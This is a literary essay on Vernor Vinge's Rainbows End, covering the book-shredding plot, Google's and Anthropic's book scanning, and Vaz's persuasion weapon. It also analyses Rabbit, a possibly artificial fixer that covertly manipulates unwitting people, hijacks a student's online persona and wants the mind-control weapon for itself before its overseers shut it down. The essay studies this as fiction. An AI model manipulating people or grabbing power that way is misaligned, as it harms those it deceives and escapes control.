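Publishers Weekly's review calls the professors' plot "somewhat quixotic", because online databanks have already made the library superfluous. The professors still object to its destruction, and one character replies that the project will store the shreds in nitrogen, where they will keep better than they did on the shelves. The paper would keep better, but nobody can read a shredded book. The shreds would mainly be useful for checking a doubtful page later.

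The errors give the protesters a stronger argument. When an ordinary scan comes out badly, someone can take the book off the shelf and scan the page again. Huertas's machine shreds the book, so anyone who suspects a mistake has to start from the same scraps that the software misread. This could matter a great deal for a rare book, though it matters little for one with copies in other libraries.

The fight is also about who controls the result. *Shotgun Meme Sequencing* compares Huertas's company to Celera, the firm that raced publicly funded scientists to sequence the human genome, and treats the struggle over the library as one over how people will get access to knowledge. Vinge worried about this in real life. In 2011 he told Shute, in *Interview with Vernor Vinge*, that the law and digital locks were being used to turn our intellectual heritage into permanent private property, which would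 be "the biggest grab in history" if it worked. But he told Farrell that the company in the novel had solved the property rights problem, so the protesters can't simply accuse it of theft.

Vinge doesn't treat the protest with complete solemnity. The shredding starts in the science fiction section because the project expects fewer complaints there.

### Two belief circles at Geisel Library

Belief circles, which are groups that share an overlay like the one on Mike Villas's canyon, are a major force in *Rainbows End*. According to Brand's review in MIT Technology Review, massively multiplayer games are the dominant form of entertainment, and fans can set their fictional worlds against each other.

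Two of these worlds compete for the library:

- **Scooch-a-mout** is a multicultural universe that resembles Pokémon. Its heroes include the Greater Scooch-a-mout and Mind Sum.
- **Dangerous Knowledge** is a fantasy in the style of Terry Pratchett, who wrote the comic Discworld novels. Its forces include the Librarians Militant.

The fight is over the imagery that covers the library. People with wearable computers can choose what they see, but most presumably see whatever a building shows them unless they change it, as the pupils at Fairmont see the school's news on its walls. The winner would therefore decide how the library looks to nearly everybody.

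The fight takes place in front of the real building, and millions watch online. After an earthquake, the university rebuilt the library with motors and a flexible structure to protect it from the next one. Software controls the motors, so whoever controls the software can move the building, and in one scene it more or less walks. In a talk to game developers that Nova (2006) excerpted in *Vernor Vinge's insights about the future of ubicomp games*, Vinge described this sort of thing as cyberspace having "leaked into the real world".

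Neither side could have planned the evening alone, because each has to respond to the other. Belief circles can assemble an audience of millions, which no single fan could do, because they already have the members, the shared imagery and a reason to show up.

The participants can't easily tell how much of the crowd is really there. In a passage Brand quotes, the network begins to fail and a character called Huynh has to step aside to find a good source of diagnostic information. Stored imagery has replaced parts of the live audience, and patches of plain reality are appearing around him.

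### Who is steering the crowd

In notes for a talk at the C5 conference, Vinge (2010) wrote that groups like belief circles would be "not so much for talking as for doing". He suggested classifying them like animals, by features such as size, lifespan, speed of response and weaknesses. Some might last only seconds. He thought a group's official purpose was perhaps its least important attribute.

He also listed ways such a group might be governed. It might have a charismatic leader, democratic rules, or no leader, with decisions emerging from what the members do. Another group might run it, which he called "puppetry". The group's weaknesses would include infiltration, hijacking and trickery.

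Rabbit at least partly controls the library fight and is using it as cover for the break-in at the biology laboratories, though to the fans it presumably looks leaderless. A fan who turns up to defend the Librarians Militant is therefore helping intruders get into a laboratory, and has probably never heard of the people who benefit.

Rabbit only needs the fans to create a big enough distraction in the right place on the right night, which is much easier than controlling what they do. The fans' ingenuity doesn't protect them from being used this way, because they are focused on beating the other side. The government's analyst teams use much of the same technology, but they have someone whose job is to ask what the fight is for.

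### Games outside the novel

In 2006 Brand asked whether Vinge would influence the actual technology, as he had with "True Names", his 1981 novella about an immersive virtual world. He seems to have influenced game designers. Doctorow writes that a surprising number of designers of alternate reality games cite *Rainbows End* as their inspiration, along with *Dream Park*, a 1981 novel by Larry Niven and Steven Barnes. Alternate reality games tell a story through websites, messages and real places, and players usually have to pool what they find.

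Shute said much the same about augmented reality in 2011, telling Vinge that many of the new industry's pioneers considered the novel a key inspiration. She was promoting an industry event at the time, and neither she nor Doctorow names any of these people. The claim is still easy to believe, because a designer can borrow the idea of a crowd playing across a real city without the contact lenses Vinge imagined.

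### The record on a card

The protesting professors beat Huertas, but they don't save their own library's books from being shredded. According to Campus Technology, they slow him down enough for a Chinese-backed group, the Informagical Coalition, to win the race by digitizing the British Museum and Library with the same technology. The result fits on a single 128-petabyte card that costs $19.99. The library part alone is twenty times as big as what Huertas got from San Diego.

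At 100 megabytes per scanned book, the card could hold more than a billion books. The museum's objects probably take up most of the space, since they are stored only at low resolution "to make it all fit".

Robert looks at the top directory and feels as though he is standing on a very high mountain. He is holding essentially everything people wrote down before 2000, except what never got into a library.

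A great library fails Clark and Chalmers' test of easy access, because finding one sentence in a book you have never heard of might take months. A search can find it while you are still thinking about the problem, which is why the library belongs in a discussion of intelligence amplification.

Vinge described a small case of this in an interview with Locus that he was proofreading in November 2008. He had searched for a mathematical term on Google and landed on the relevant page of a digitized book that was old enough to be out of copyright, which gave him "a little frisson of future shock". He also wished for a service that would let him search the books he owned, some of which were in boxes in his garage. He had presumably read many of them, but he couldn't use them when he needed them.

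The card is also less like memory than Otto's notebook is, because Otto wrote his entries himself and accepted them as true, while nobody has read most of what is on the card. Much of it must be wrong or contradict the rest, so Robert still needs the judgment that Louise Chumlig teaches if he wants to do more than browse.

The crowd outside the library shows a different kind of amplification. Vinge told Shute that augmented reality was central both to amplifying individuals and to the Internet route. The card mainly helps individuals, while belief circles let large numbers of people act together.

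In his C5 notes, Vinge hoped that networks and computers could produce a step as great as the ancient collaborations that created the modern human mind. His best evidence was Wikipedia. Ten years earlier he would have expected vandals to cripple it, and its success so far had made him more hopeful. The riot at Geisel Library gives much less reason for hope about crowds. The fans there don't know what their work is for, unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, who can see the encyclopedia they are making.

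### Google's scanners

Vinge had been working on *Rainbows End* for some time when he heard that Google was digitizing libraries. The novel took him about five years, and he told Locus he was afraid events would make the story look silly before he turned it in. He changed some of the emphasis in the library plot and added a conversation in which one character says, roughly, that people have already done this, and another explains why the new project is different.

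Vinge kept the shredder because he liked the image. He knew it would be a nightmare for librarians, although finding floor space for books is one of their main problems. He also joked that it solved one intellectual property issue, since "afterwards you still have only one copy!"

In 2008 Vinge thought it very reasonable to expect that everything published before 2000 would be digitized and accessible by about 2025. While he was correcting the interview, Google and the Authors Guild, which had sued over the scanning, announced a settlement. He expected the settlement to have momentous consequences but suspected there would be "gotchas and glitches for all concerned".

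He was right about the glitches. The settlement would have let Google sell access to many out-of-print books without getting permission from each copyright owner. A federal judge, Denny Chin, rejected a revised version in March 2011, partly because it would have given Google too great an advantage over competitors. In 2013 Chin ruled that scanning the books for search and showing short extracts was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. An appeals court agreed in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

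As a result, people can search millions of books but often can't read the page they find. Vinge's forecast was much more accurate about digitization than about access.

### Anthropic's cut-up books

Vinge also expected ordinary scanning to improve until nobody needed to destroy a book, and he told Farrell that reality would almost certainly overtake this part of the story well before 2025. But according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal judge rules AI training is fair use in Anthropic copyright case*, the AI company Anthropic spent millions of dollars on printed books, stripped off the bindings, cut the pages, scanned them and discarded the originals. Cutting a book neatly keeps its pages in order, so Anthropic didn't have to piece the text back together.

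Three authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, treated three of Anthropic's practices differently, as Sookman (2025) reports in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*:

- Using the books to train Anthropic's Claude models was fair use.
- Scanning the books it had bought was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a printed one and Anthropic didn't distribute it.
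- Anthropic had no right to keep pirated books in its library.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, according to PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense*. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

Alsup wrote of the printed books, "The print original was destroyed. One replaced the other." Vinge had made this point about the single copy as a joke, but Alsup used it in the court's reasoning.

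The comparison with the Librareome has limits. Anthropic cut up copies it had bought from distributors and retailers, and no research library lost its collection. Anthropic also put its scans in a private library, so outsiders benefit from them only through what its models learned. In the novel, anyone can buy the record for $19.99 and search it directly.

Boris Mann's *Rainbows End: what lessons can we take from future worlds?* (2026) quotes a Bluesky user called Gordon, who thought we were "basically living in the first chapter" of the novel. Gordon's list of resemblances includes self-driving cars, disinformation campaigns, "mischievous rogue agents" and "anti-book-shredding protests", though he gives no example of such a protest. Vinge's professors want to keep the books, whereas the authors who sued Anthropic were objecting to the copying of their work.

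## Rabbit, the fixer nobody can identify

The list that Boris Mann quoted in September 2026 includes "mischievous rogue agents", presumably AI programs that carry out tasks for people and sometimes misbehave. Their counterpart in *Rainbows End* is Rabbit, although nobody in the novel establishes that Rabbit is a program.

When other characters in the San Diego works do something extraordinary, they usually do it with the help of software, a staff, a drug or special training. Rabbit may simply have more help than anyone else, or it may be the first superhuman mind in the story. Vinge supplies plenty of clues, some for each explanation.

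### How Rabbit puts a plan together

In the novel's first chapter, the intelligence officers Alfred Vaz, Günberk Braun and Keiko Mitsuri meet Rabbit at a café table in Barcelona. Only Vaz is there in person. Rabbit appears as a gray rabbit in a top hat, pulls a tiny tea service from behind the salt and pepper, and offers to solve any problem for clients who meet its terms. The officers want temporary control of a large biology laboratory in San Diego. They first give Rabbit thirty days to survey the laboratory's security and show that it can supply local people for physical work there. Rabbit sees at once that they want someone expendable between themselves and the Americans, but it agrees to do the work for a high price.

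Rabbit says the answer boards, where strangers work on problems together, might do almost as well, almost as fast, at a thousandth of the cost. Unlike people on an answer board, though, most of Rabbit's recruits don't know what question they are answering. When Vaz compares the job to a government crash program, Rabbit replies that markets work better: "You just have to fool the market into cooperating."

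Rabbit's way into the laboratory is Alice Gu, who is preparing to audit it. According to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 9 Summary*, Rabbit takes an interest in Robert because of her. It reaches him, and then her, in four steps:

1. It appears to Miri as a little girl and suggests that a graduate student might be able to help her grandfather.
2. Miri looks for one and finds Zulfikar Sharif, who wants to write about Robert. Shmoop's *Rabbit / The Mysterious Stranger* wonders whether Rabbit also tampered with her search.
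3. Rabbit hijacks Sharif's online persona and, as the Mysterious Stranger, offers Robert his poetry back.
4. Robert hides a small box in the bathroom that Alice uses, as Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 16 Summary* recounts. The box collects biometric data that will help him get past the laboratory's security.

Sharif knows that somebody is using his persona, but he would have to erase his whole system, including his work, to get rid of the intruder. Miri sometimes takes over the persona too. According to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 15 Summary*, the Stranger tells Robert that Sharif's image will look slightly green and sinister whenever the Stranger is in control.

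The professors who oppose the book shredding have their own reason to enter the laboratories: Max Huertas stores the shredded paper there. They plan to get in through old steam tunnels and delay his project by temporarily gluing the scraps together. Some also have personal motives. Winston Blount hopes to be a dean again, according to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 26 Summary*. Carlos Rivera wants to stop lapsing into Mandarin. Outside, the fans want their own fictional world to cover the library.

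Rabbit combines these wishes into one plan. The fans draw attention away from the tunnels, Robert gets the professors past security, and the professors bring in the equipment that Vaz needs. The professors think they are defending books, and none of them has to know who hired Rabbit.

When Vaz defends Rabbit's record, Braun replies that those were research projects and that Rabbit may be a good "weaver of geniuses". He seems to mean someone who finds exceptional people, gives each a piece of a problem and combines their results into something none of them could have produced alone. Braun doubts that this skill will carry over to a secret operation. But the break-in requires much the same skill, except that the people involved mustn't see how the pieces fit together.

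Rabbit describes itself as a "gentle cloud of coincidence". The people it helps can easily credit their success to luck or their own cleverness. Tommie Parker, the old hacker, learns during the break-in that somebody has used him and that he isn't as good as he thought. Sharif, though innocent, fares worst. He loses his university place and has to leave the United States because outsiders can't easily separate what he did from what Rabbit did in his name.

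### Four readings

Nobody in the story finds out who or what is doing the weaving. There are four main possibilities:

- **A gifted human with helpers:** one person, perhaps a very young one, directs software, hired experts and unwitting recruits, much as Vaz directs his analysts.
- **A program:** an artificial mind runs on computers somewhere and finds people to do what it can't do itself.
- **A network mind:** nobody built Rabbit, and no single person or program controls it. People and programs passed so much subcontracted work to one another that the system as a whole began to think.
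- **A mixture:** one or more people have joined themselves so closely to programs and helpers that no single part is Rabbit.

On his site, The Alexandrian, Justin Alexander proposes that Rabbit is a network mind. He connects this idea to Vinge's 1993 list of routes to superhuman intelligence, which includes a large network and its users waking up together. Alexander finds the other three routes in Vinge's earlier fiction, including amplified humans in "Bookworm, Run!" and a biologically superior mind in *Tatja Grimm's World*. He thinks Vinge created Rabbit to try out the one route that was missing.

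Writers don't have to complete a pattern, however neat it is. Alexander calls his view a gut feeling and says he reached it late in the book.

Pulizzi also takes Rabbit to be an emergent artificial intelligence, and explains why most characters never consider the idea. They are so used to dealing with each other as images that one more strange image doesn't surprise them. They also can't tell from Rabbit's appearance whether it is a machine, since ordinary people in this world may look just as strange.

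### The clues in Barcelona

During the café meeting, European intelligence estimates a 75% probability that the mind behind the image is in North America. This fits a human and a program running on a particular group of computers equally well, and it fits a mixture if its main members live close together. A network mind might not be on any one continent, so the estimate counts slightly against Alexander. But the analysts seem to have estimated the mind's location without considering whether it was all in one place.

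When Vaz mentions a laboratory, Rabbit freezes, then sits back and appears to consult itself. The Europeans estimate a 65% chance that it isn't sharing the big picture with anyone. The remaining 35% is quite high for a secret operation. The estimate makes a single planner, human or machine, more likely than a group of people who all know the plan. Rabbit could still be a network mind, because the subcontractors who formed it wouldn't know the plan either.

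The Europeans are 95% sure that Rabbit isn't a tool of China or the United States. This is a clue about who employs Rabbit, and any of the four could be working for itself. It also makes Rabbit a little less likely to be a program, if only a great power could build one so capable.

Indian intelligence is even more confident in the last two assumptions. But Rabbit soon sees through all three agencies, so their estimates are less trustworthy than their precision makes them seem.

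Rabbit hops away through the crowd and into an alley, and none of the agencies can identify it. Braun, annoyed, bets that it is fourteen years old and desperate to show off. A brilliant teenager would fit well in Vinge's San Diego, where thirteen-year-olds routinely do difficult mathematics. But Braun is judging only by Rabbit's manners, and a program or a network mind, which would probably be younger than fourteen, could be childish too.

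Mitsuri, who trained in sociology, is more cautious. Braun fears that Rabbit is incompetent, and Vaz thinks it has just the right amount of talent. She asks what happens if both are wrong and Rabbit is much more capable than they think. It might take over the operation or join their enemy. She agrees to go ahead only if they prepare plans to abort the operation and destroy Rabbit, and update them as Rabbit makes progress. She turns out to be right about its ability, so Rabbit is very unlikely to be a teenager working alone. That doesn't rule out a teenager with excellent helpers, or any of the other readings.

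Rabbit also seems to fall for clues that the officers have planted. It remarks on Vaz's Colombian accent, and they conclude that it takes them for South American drug lords. Vaz is pleased that it noticed all the clues. Yet Rabbit has already joked that they might be the EU Intelligence Board, and it claims always to know much more than it reveals. It may have believed the false clues, or it may have repeated them because its clients wanted to hear them. A human, a machine or anything in between could have done either.

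### The clues in San Diego

Vaz's confidence doesn't last long. In chapter 9, Rabbit turns up in his secret office, having worked out that its clients are the intelligence agencies of the European Union, India and Japan. It leaves a carrot's green top, which stays there for three days.

The greens are presumably an image that Vaz can't remove, which would embarrass a spymaster. They show that Rabbit can get into very secure systems. A program or a network mind might find this easier than a person, but a person could recruit good hackers, and Rabbit's entire business is finding people who can do what its clients can't.

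By chapter 17, Braun and Mitsuri think Rabbit might be an artificial intelligence, according to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 17 Summary*. They are better placed to judge than anyone else looking for Rabbit, so their suspicion lends some support to both the idea that it is a program and the idea that it is a network mind. But Pulizzi notes that the officers who suspect this can't prove it.

On the night of the break-in, Rabbit does several demanding tasks at once. According to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 22 Summary*, it accompanies Vaz into the building above the tunnels. It is also managing the library riot, and it apparently uses Sharif's persona to stay with the professors. One unaided person could hardly do all this, which suggests a program, a network mind or a mixture. Rabbit could still be a human with helpers, since Bob Gu, who is human, guards the whole southwestern United States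 that night with a small group of Marines and thousands of analysts.

Chapter 25, which includes Rabbit's point of view, shows that Rabbit is proud of the riot and thinks it has outclassed the espionage the riot was meant to hide. Rabbit is also amused that Vaz and his partners, despite the carrot greens and other hints, "had not realized whence his powers came, or how great they were."

This is the closest the novel comes to an explanation, and it is frustratingly vague. If Rabbit's powers come from somewhere, Rabbit would seem to be separate from their source. That fits a human with helpers, a program that hires people, or a mixture with somebody at its center. It fits a network mind slightly less well, since the network mind would itself be the source. But people also talk about where their strength comes from without meaning that it belongs to somebody else.

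The passage also gives Rabbit a single point of view, pride and a sense of humor. These traits sound human, but Vinge had little choice, since readers can follow Rabbit's thoughts only if they seem fairly ordinary.

Rabbit then learns that Vaz is hiding a means of mind control in the laboratory. It considers reporting him, but decides that the same power in its own hands "could be glorious fun". Pulizzi gives it a more calculating motive, saying that Rabbit wants to extend its abilities beyond the networks and into the physical world. Rabbit's own words sound more childish than that, which supports Braun's guess that it is a teenager. It could also be a powerful program with a child's judgment, which would be more alarming.

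Brand calls Rabbit the novel's "hidden hero", which seems generous. Rabbit helps ruin Vaz's project, but it had wanted the weapon for itself. In chapter 28 it celebrates by announcing that it has won, then corrects this to "we saved mankind".

Braun's analysts decide that Rabbit has a "childish ego" and can't resist showing off, and plenty of its behavior supports them. When Rabbit appears to Miri as a little girl, it says that it is all ears and grows a pair of rabbit ears, a joke it had already made in Barcelona. Signing its work this way looks like real vanity, because it makes Rabbit easy to recognize for anyone hunting it.

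Vinge gave Farrell a different reason in 2006. He admitted that it was a little unrealistic for a wanted character to always look and behave the same way. To escape modern surveillance, Rabbit would have to suppress every similarity between its appearances, and then no ordinary reader could recognize it. Vinge pointed out that he and most of his readers had normal human abilities, so he gave Rabbit something like a trademark. He thought Rabbit might also have other forms, at least one of which readers could spot. The constant shape is therefore mostly a help to the reader and weak evidence for any of the four readings.

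Vinge chose a rabbit because rabbits and coyotes are classic tricksters in folklore. He said that Rabbit behaves like a trickster and seems to consider itself one, though he wasn't claiming that it was a god.

### Cancelling the certificates

In chapter 17, Braun finds a weakness in Rabbit's operations, which all depend on one institution, Credit Suisse. Shmoop describes the bank as the source of Rabbit's credit, while Alexander writes about certificates, the credentials that establish trust among people and machines on the network. The title of chapter 27, "The Revocation Attack", supports Alexander, because authorities revoke certificates. Vaz had also mentioned in Barcelona that Rabbit held hard-to-get certificates.

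If Rabbit were a network mind that had grown out of everybody's subcontracting, it should depend on many authorities in many countries. Its reliance on one institution makes it look more like a customer who opened an account there. This is probably the best clue against Alexander's reading, although a mind could conceivably have emerged among the clients of one large bank.

Rabbit has already lost some of its connections by the time the officers use this weakness. Vaz cuts it off from Sharif's persona, and it reaches Robert again through Parker's laptop. The professors then disconnect the laptop to stop Vaz from watching them, which also cuts off Rabbit. But Robert finds an email with an attached PDF of advice on how to "Survive and Prosper during the Next Thirty Minutes". Rabbit had prepared for losing contact, as any competent planner could, so some of its help doesn't depend on a live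 connection.

Soon afterward, the officers decide to stop Rabbit for good. Analysts report corrupt data from one part of the laboratory, and Vaz knows he isn't responsible. He also learns that Miri is back inside. According to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 27 Summary*, the officers bring down Credit Suisse, and about 10% of the European economy with it. They would hardly do this to stop a teenage prankster, so by now they must be taking Mitsuri's worry very seriously.

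Rabbit appears to Vaz once more to gloat, then spins around, moans and dissolves like the Wicked Witch of the West. The officers wrongly think it is gone, according to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 29 Summary*.

Alexander thinks that cancelling the certificates was "literally killing [Rabbit's] brain", not just cutting off his access to services. Alexander's elegant explanation is that Rabbit's thoughts took place in the work that people and programs did for one another. They cooperated because the certificates told them whom to trust. Without that trust, the mind they had formed would stop working, even if each person and program was unharmed.

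But Vaz would see almost the same collapse under the other readings. A human fixer without certificates could no longer hire experts, pay them or get into other people's systems. A program would lose its helpers too, along with any computers that had accepted its credentials. If Rabbit were a mixture of people and programs, they would lose contact with one another.

Vaz also becomes much less capable that night when he loses his link to his analysts, even though his brain still works.

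The farewell doesn't help identify Rabbit either. Rabbit loves an audience and borrows its death scene from a famous film, and somebody who was merely losing a connection might give the same performance.

A better test is what would remain of Rabbit afterward. A human would still have a body and a memory, and could start again under new certificates. A program might have stored a copy of itself. A network mind would leave behind only the programs and the people who had unknowingly been part of it. If they later formed another such mind, it might not remember Rabbit's promises.

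In the epilogue, set six weeks later, Rivera has got his wish and now speaks Mandarin only when he wants to. Blount is back at the university, but as an administrative assistant. The current dean was once a secretary, so Blount may still have a chance at that job. Robert still cannot write poetry. Rivera believes that Rabbit is still around and still helping people. The government evidently thinks he may be right, since it lets Robert go home partly in case Rabbit contacts him.

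If Rabbit is keeping its promises, something that remembers them has survived. That would make it more likely that Rabbit is a human, a program with a backup, or a mixture that includes one of these. It would count against a network mind that existed only in the certified connections, but not against one that had stored its memories elsewhere. But Rivera may have recovered without Rabbit's help. Rabbit has always disguised its help as coincidence, so neither Rivera nor the reader can tell whether it helped him.

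Robert worries that Rabbit might still deliver. He likes his new talent, yet his last thought in the book is "What if I can have it all?" Shmoop's *What's Up With the Ending?* suggests that this may be bait for a sequel.

### Vinge's own answer

Farrell asked Vinge whether Rabbit was an artificial intelligence. Vinge laughed and said he didn't think there was "a sure answer within the text of the book". He said readers couldn't work out exactly what Rabbit was from the clues, but he had some theories of his own and hoped to write them down eventually.

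Vinge did give one substantial hint when he compared Rabbit with Vaz and his large staff. He described Rabbit as an exaggeration of things that seem mundane in the story. This favors a human with helpers or a mixture. It also fits a network mind, which would involve the same kind of cooperation on a much larger scale. A self-contained program fits less well, because it would differ in kind from Vaz and his staff.

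Elsewhere in the interview, Vinge contrasted the slow change in *Rainbows End* with other forms of the Singularity, in which transhumans suddenly appear, perhaps because somebody "got AI right". This is also evidence against Rabbit being a self-contained program, but only moderate evidence, because Vinge was keeping a secret for his next book and had no duty to give fair hints.

A mixture seems to fit best. It can have one person's vanity and still work in many places at once, and it can collapse when its members lose their certificates while part of it survives. But it fits partly because it is the vaguest of the four explanations, and with a few adjustments it could explain almost anything Rabbit does.

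Rabbit is an example of intelligence amplification only if there is a person behind it. If that person is a teenager, Rabbit is the most successful example in the San Diego works. If Rabbit is only a program, it is simply hiring humans to work for it.

Vinge told Farrell that he had many ideas for a sequel, including who Rabbit is and where the laboratory's escaped mice go. He had a three-book contract with Tor, thought one of the books could be the sequel, and said he would be disappointed not to write it. Brand reported that year that Vinge was planning a sequel, and Harvey thought one was inevitable because the novel left so many plot threads unresolved.

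By late 2008, Vinge was working on a sequel to his far-future novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and had no near-future novel planned. He told Locus that *Rainbows End* "certainly cries out for a sequel", but that it might be a good idea to wait ten years to give himself more time to think. He died in 2024 without publishing a sequel to *Rainbows End*.

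## Alfred Vaz and the weapon of persuasion

Alfred Vaz, the Indian spymaster who helps hire Rabbit, is developing the mind control that Rabbit briefly wants for itself. He thinks nothing else can save the world from its own inventions. The danger is real, because the computers and quick alliances that make people in the San Diego stories more capable also make it easier for some of them to commit mass murder.

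### Fifty-dollar weapons

In the novel's first chapter, which Macmillan released as an excerpt, Vaz looks down at Barcelona's harbor from an old fortress and reviews how the means of mass killing have spread. In the twentieth century, only a couple of nations could destroy the world. By 2000, dozens of countries were gaining the ability to destroy civilization, though most of their rulers had the sense not to use it. The great powers dealt with the exceptions, sometimes leaving the land radioactive. In the 2010s, regional and racial hate groups got access to the technology of mass death. Now cults and small criminal gangs can afford it, and a dozen lines of research might eventually give world-killing weapons to "anyone having a bad hair day".

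Vinge told Farrell that if a $50 device could kill everybody in a country, anyone in a bad mood would threaten national survival. He remembered a John Brunner story in which a time traveler comes from a future where humanity has died out. Weapons had become so cheap that angry individuals killed everyone, without a great war.

Vinge didn't think the real world of 2006 was close to this. Even nuclear terrorism scared him less than the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, with its 10,000 or 20,000 warheads. He told Reason that nuclear war between states was still the most likely threat to human existence, and that terrorism would eventually threaten it too if neither war nor the Singularity came first.

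Governments in the novel can't shut down the research, because they depend on it. In the 1980s and 1990s they learned that a modern state succeeds by having as many educated people as possible and giving them "credible freedom". Vaz calls the result a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Hundreds of millions of creative people keep inventing better defenses and, innocently, better weapons.

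The defenses are good. Vaz can look down at the freight containers in the harbor and see certification that none of them holds a nuclear bomb or a plague. Only someone in his job would find it reassuring that nobody has lost a city in more than five years.

### The test at the soccer match

Researchers in the novel have studied irresistible persuasion, or YGBM, for over a century. Some version of it has worked in controlled laboratories for ten years, but Vaz needs it to work on people who haven't volunteered.

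Vaz's field test at a soccer match made some infected people crave honeyed nougat when they saw an advertisement for a dating service. The match also carried a nougat advertisement, but only to give everyone an innocent explanation for the jump in sales.

The virus, a Pseudomimivirus, apparently caused that July's epidemic. In the opening passage that Boing Boing reprinted, this especially embarrasses the European disease center, which had justified its enormous budget by stopping an earlier terrorist plague based on the same virus. This time a journalist in Seattle identified the virus first. Vinge calls the embarrassment "the first bit of dumb luck." Günberk Braun's drills at the center then exposed the nougat test.

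Braun at first thought he had found a new way to deliver a plague. An attacker could infect people quietly and make them sick later with a signal, and the nougat craving would be a harmless stand-in for the sickness. But when Keiko Mitsuri asks what a great power would gain from that, Braun admits it would make sense only for a cult. His analysts have since concluded that the craving was an essential part of the test. The craving was much more precise than a test of triggering disease would require, so the attackers must have been practicing control over what people want.

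Vaz confirms this and says his own analysts think the enemy could have "higher semantic control" within a year. He seems to mean control over complicated beliefs as well as cravings. The estimate is honest because it is based on the schedule for his own project.

Braun suspects the Americans, because whoever ran the test was patient and professional, and because great powers don't develop weapons in laboratories they don't own. Mitsuri points out that the San Diego laboratories serve researchers from all over the world. Vaz has been hiding among them for three years.

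If the three of them fail, Braun says, it could be "the end of history" and of all striving for good against evil. Some people under an ordinary tyranny still know that they are being oppressed, but YGBM might make even those people sincerely approve, so that nobody would object.

Vaz thinks Braun has it backwards. Once he has the higher controls, he plans to spread the infection through whole populations and then arrange a few broadcasts that everybody will watch. He would control the people near him more directly. He thinks the world would then be "under adult supervision" for the first time in history.

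### Vaz's argument in numbers

Vaz never sets out his reasoning formally, and he leaves the point about surveillance mostly unspoken, but his thoughts on the hill above Barcelona come to roughly this:

1. Free and creative people keep making weapons of mass death cheaper and easier to get.
2. A few people will always be willing to use them.
3. Nobody can watch everyone closely enough to stop those few every time.
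4. Control over belief would stop them from wanting to, and the rest of human creativity could continue.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this worries him. As an illustration, suppose that anyone with access to such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. Multiplying that by the number of people with access gives the expected number of attacks:

| People with access | Expected attacks |
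|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 a year |
| 1 billion | 1,000 a year |

With a million people, the chance of at least one attack within a year is about 63%. With a billion, each person's yearly chance would have to fall to one in 100 billion to keep attacks to one per century.

I chose the one-in-a-million figure only for convenience, and real people are neither identical nor independent of one another.

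 A smaller figure would only delay the problem, though, as long as access keeps growing.

### Bostrom's black ball

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We can't put a ball back, and he thinks we have avoided a black one so far by luck.

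Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Physicists couldn't have kept the secret for long, and governments couldn't have confiscated all the glass.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals, the world can't reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs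 to this group, which would be over 8,000 in a world of eight billion.

He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He is more careful than Vaz about what makes a weapon dangerous. Most cities might survive if five fairly skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilization would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a germ that killed billions.

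The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any of the other usual examples. This is a good objection to anyone who claims that the real world is already following Vaz's history. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, since a single unlucky discovery could happen without a trend. Hanson also warns that reasoning from very unlikely extremes can lead to bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

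### Fewer enemies

Governments in the novel have already tried giving people fewer reasons to kill, which is one alternative to controlling them. Through "a succession of happy miracles", some of them Vaz's own work, they truly addressed the legitimate grievances of disaffected peoples. Vinge told Farrell that some people full of hatred might be reasonable if nobody had wronged them, and he considered reducing real injustice a major defense against terrorism.

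The Steelypips review of the novel quotes the phrase about happy miracles with obvious disbelief. The skepticism is fair, because Vinge resolves some of the world's worst conflicts in a sentence. This brevity also makes Vaz's case look stronger than it should, since Vinge tells readers that the humane solution has succeeded and still isn't enough, without showing how anyone achieved it.

Bostrom explains why reducing the number of dangerous people might not be enough. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to destroy civilization with a future weapon. It might be one person or many thousands, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of dangerous people is a change of only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers five orders, that removes about 6% of the risk, in line with his estimate of 5% or 10%.

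Reducing grievances is still worth doing for other reasons, and it could provide more time. Bostrom thinks changing or screening people's motives could help most in the early years of a technology, when only specialists in a few laboratories can use it.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom puts more hope in surveillance than Vaz does. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs examine the recordings as they come in. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed, speaks to the wearer or sends the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He also thinks the world would need strong global governance, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could become a base for attacks on the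 others.

In the illustration with a billion people, a system that stopped 99.9% of attacks would still let one through every year. To let through only one per century, it would have to stop 99.999%. Vaz is therefore right that ordinary surveillance would fail against a weapon that widespread, but Bostrom's system goes far beyond ordinary surveillance.

Harvey's review in Strange Horizons describes the novel's surveillance as so pervasive that people can no longer keep secrets and rely on systematic disinformation instead. Vaz has nevertheless managed to run a secret weapons program on American soil for years, partly because he is one of the people conducting the surveillance.

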